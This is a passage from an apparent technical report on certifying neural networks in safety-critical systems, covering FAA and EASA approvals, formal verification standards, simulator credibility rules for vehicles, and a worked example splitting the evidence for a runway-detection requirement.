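No publicly documented approval appears to have used a proof about a neural network as evidence. The best-documented case is Collins Aerospace's small network, which recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose this function because the risk was low. The pilot makes the decision, and the function is only Level D. The company described the network's design and operating domain, its training data and process, and test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper, a document that records how the developer may show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues' account doesn't mention a proof. Evans (2025), in *Certifying the Future*, reports that Collins worked with the FAA on this for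 more than a year.

Collins has also tried a formal method on an avionics network. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) presents a way to bound the error of a network that approximates a known function with a few inputs. The method divides the input space into regions and uses a verifier to try to prove that the error stays below a threshold throughout each one. Where the proof fails, the developer samples or generates more data and divides the region further.

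For example, suppose engineers know that the correct output is 5 at the centre of a region and within 0.2 of that everywhere else in the region. If a verifier proves that the network's output stays between 4.9 and 5.1, the network's error there is at most 0.3. The proof gives a generalisation bound without statistics, but it requires a function that gives the correct output for chosen inputs. The talk's abstract doesn't name the avionics function or mention an approval.

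Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals of machine-learning systems by the end of 2025. The agency's September 2026 overview lists guidance, proposed rules and research, but no approved system.

### Standards that discuss formal methods

ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard published in 2023, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks. For example, a developer can use it to prove *stability*, meaning that an output stays the same or within limits over a set of inputs, or *reachability*, which concerns the outputs or states a system can get to. The standard gives developers and assessors a common vocabulary, but the developer still has to supply the set of inputs. For a photograph, this set is usually the neighbourhood of a known image, so the proof has all the limits of local robustness.

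The *Machine learning handbook* (November 2024) from ECSS, the body that sets European space standards, states that existing software requirements are unsuitable for verifying learning systems in critical applications. It excludes the most critical software, Category A, and cites several papers on network verification. It also recommends a "safety cage", in which other software keeps the system within safe limits if the network makes a mistake. Proving that the cage works can be much easier than proving that the network does, provided the cage doesn't depend on the same camera.

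### Road rules and the credibility of simulators

For cars, ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even though no component has failed, such as a camera system not detecting a white truck against a bright sky. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The aim is to make hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown, rare enough. A simulator-based proof helps only with the unknown scenarios that the simulator can render. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this approach to AI components. It covers AI safety requirements, datasets and the argument that the system is safe. Neither document requires a proof about the network.

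Vehicle regulations cover simulators in more detail. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, allows simulation as evidence, particularly for scenarios that are hard to stage. The manufacturer must show what the simulator covers, that it is valid for the scenario, and that its results agree with physical tests.

EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, has a more detailed credibility assessment with five parts:

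- *capability*: what the simulation can do, and the risks of relying on it;
- *accuracy*: how well it reproduces measured data;
- *correctness*: whether its data and algorithms are sound;
- *usability*: what training its users need and how well the organisation manages its use;
- *fitness for purpose*: whether it suits the vehicle's operating domain.

The manufacturer has to validate both the whole toolchain and its parts, such as the sensor models, and estimate the remaining uncertainty.

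*Methodology, Procedures and Protocols for Evaluation of Applications and Virtual Test Facilities*, a report by Gruyer, Régnier and colleagues from a French research project, describes tests used to validate a camera model. The researchers photographed calibration charts with three real cameras, simulated the same charts and compared lens distortion and the darkening towards the edges of the image. Such laboratory tests can establish that the simulator models the lens correctly, but not that its streets look like real streets.

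These rules were written with simulated tests in mind, and a proof depends more heavily on the simulator than such tests do. If a hundred track tests match their simulations, that is good evidence that the simulator is accurate in those scenarios and others like them. A proof also relies on the simulator in parts of the range where nobody has compared it with reality. If the simulator draws pedestrians too brightly at dusk, the network may be proved safe in the conditions where it fails.

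If a generator is trained on simulated images, the developer has to bound how far the generator's images differ from the simulator's and how far the simulator's images differ from the camera's, then add the two bounds.

### A runway requirement, part by part

The FAA has sponsored research on runway perception for years, including FAA's *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021). Consider this illustrative requirement:

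*The network shall locate the runway's corners to within two pixels whenever the aircraft is 500 to 3,000 metres from the runway, in daylight with a visibility of at least 5,000 metres.*

In the notation of CAMUS, S contains the aircraft's position and orientation, the visibility, the sun's position and the appearance of the runway. The list q(s) contains the true positions of the corners in the image. The developer can divide the evidence as follows:

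| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The network locates the corners in every simulated image from S | Proof |
| It still does so if each pixel value changes by up to d | Proof |
| Two pixels of error give an acceptable error in the aircraft's position | Proof, using geometry |
| Real images are within d of the simulated ones | Simulator validation, with photographs from known positions |
| Simulated haze looks like real haze at the same visibility | Simulator validation |
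| S includes the runways and conditions the aircraft will meet | Flight data and expert review |
| The network doesn't mistake a road or taxiway for the runway | Test data, and proof for those the simulator includes |
| The installed network gives the same answers as the verified one | Tests on the aircraft's hardware |

The proofs in the first two rows are well beyond what researchers have achieved for landing. Seen from 3,000 metres, a 45-metre-wide runway is about 3 pixels wide in an image that is 224 pixels wide and spans 60 degrees. In an image 32 pixels wide, like those in the braking proofs, it would be less than half a pixel wide. A narrower field of view would help, but the runway could then drop out of the image when the aircraft turns.

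Haze limits what the pixel margin d can be. Visibility is roughly the distance over which haze removes 95% of the contrast. If the runway differs from the surrounding ground by C₀ at close range, then at distance L and visibility V the difference is about

C = C₀ · e^(−3L/V).

Suppose C₀ is 0.6 on the scale from 0 to 1, and pixel values are proportional to brightness. At 3,000 metres with a visibility of 5,000 metres, C is about 0.1. A proof about an object is possible only if its contrast exceeds 2d, so d must be below 0.05, or about 13 of the 255 brightness levels. The calibrated limits that Xu and colleagues obtained for Gaussian splats averaged about 0.093. With that d, no proof is possible beyond about 1,950 metres in this haze. The developer would have to improve the simulator, shorten the range or require better visibility.

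The formula also assumes uniform haze. Gruyer and colleagues compare the formula with a more detailed fog simulator at a visibility of 20 metres, and they examine how droplet size affects the light that gets through the fog. A single visibility figure may therefore not be enough to predict what the camera records.

Flight data must establish how often the aircraft meets something outside S, such as a runway partly covered in snow or closed for repairs. By the 3/n rule, it takes 30,000 randomly chosen approaches without such a case to show with 95% confidence that this happens on fewer than 1 in 10,000 approaches. Thousands of frames from one approach count as only one observation, because they all show the same runway in nearly the same weather.

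In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) build a safety argument for an AI system that helps align an aircraft with the runway. They use the *Overarching Properties*, a general approach that requires the developer to show that the intended behaviour is defined correctly and completely, that the system behaves that way in foreseeable conditions, and that anything else in the system has no unacceptable effect on safety. A proof mainly supports the claim about how the system behaves. The claim that the intended behaviour is completely defined depends on the choice of S, which engineers have to justify from their knowledge of airports and weather.

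The function's criticality may matter more than any of this evidence. A display that highlights the runway for a pilot might qualify as Level C or D. A system that lands the aircraft by itself would probably be Level A or B, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not initially accept machine-learning components at those levels. The first issue of ED-324 won't cover those levels either, so a developer with a complete proof for an automatic landing system would still have no agreed standard to submit it under.
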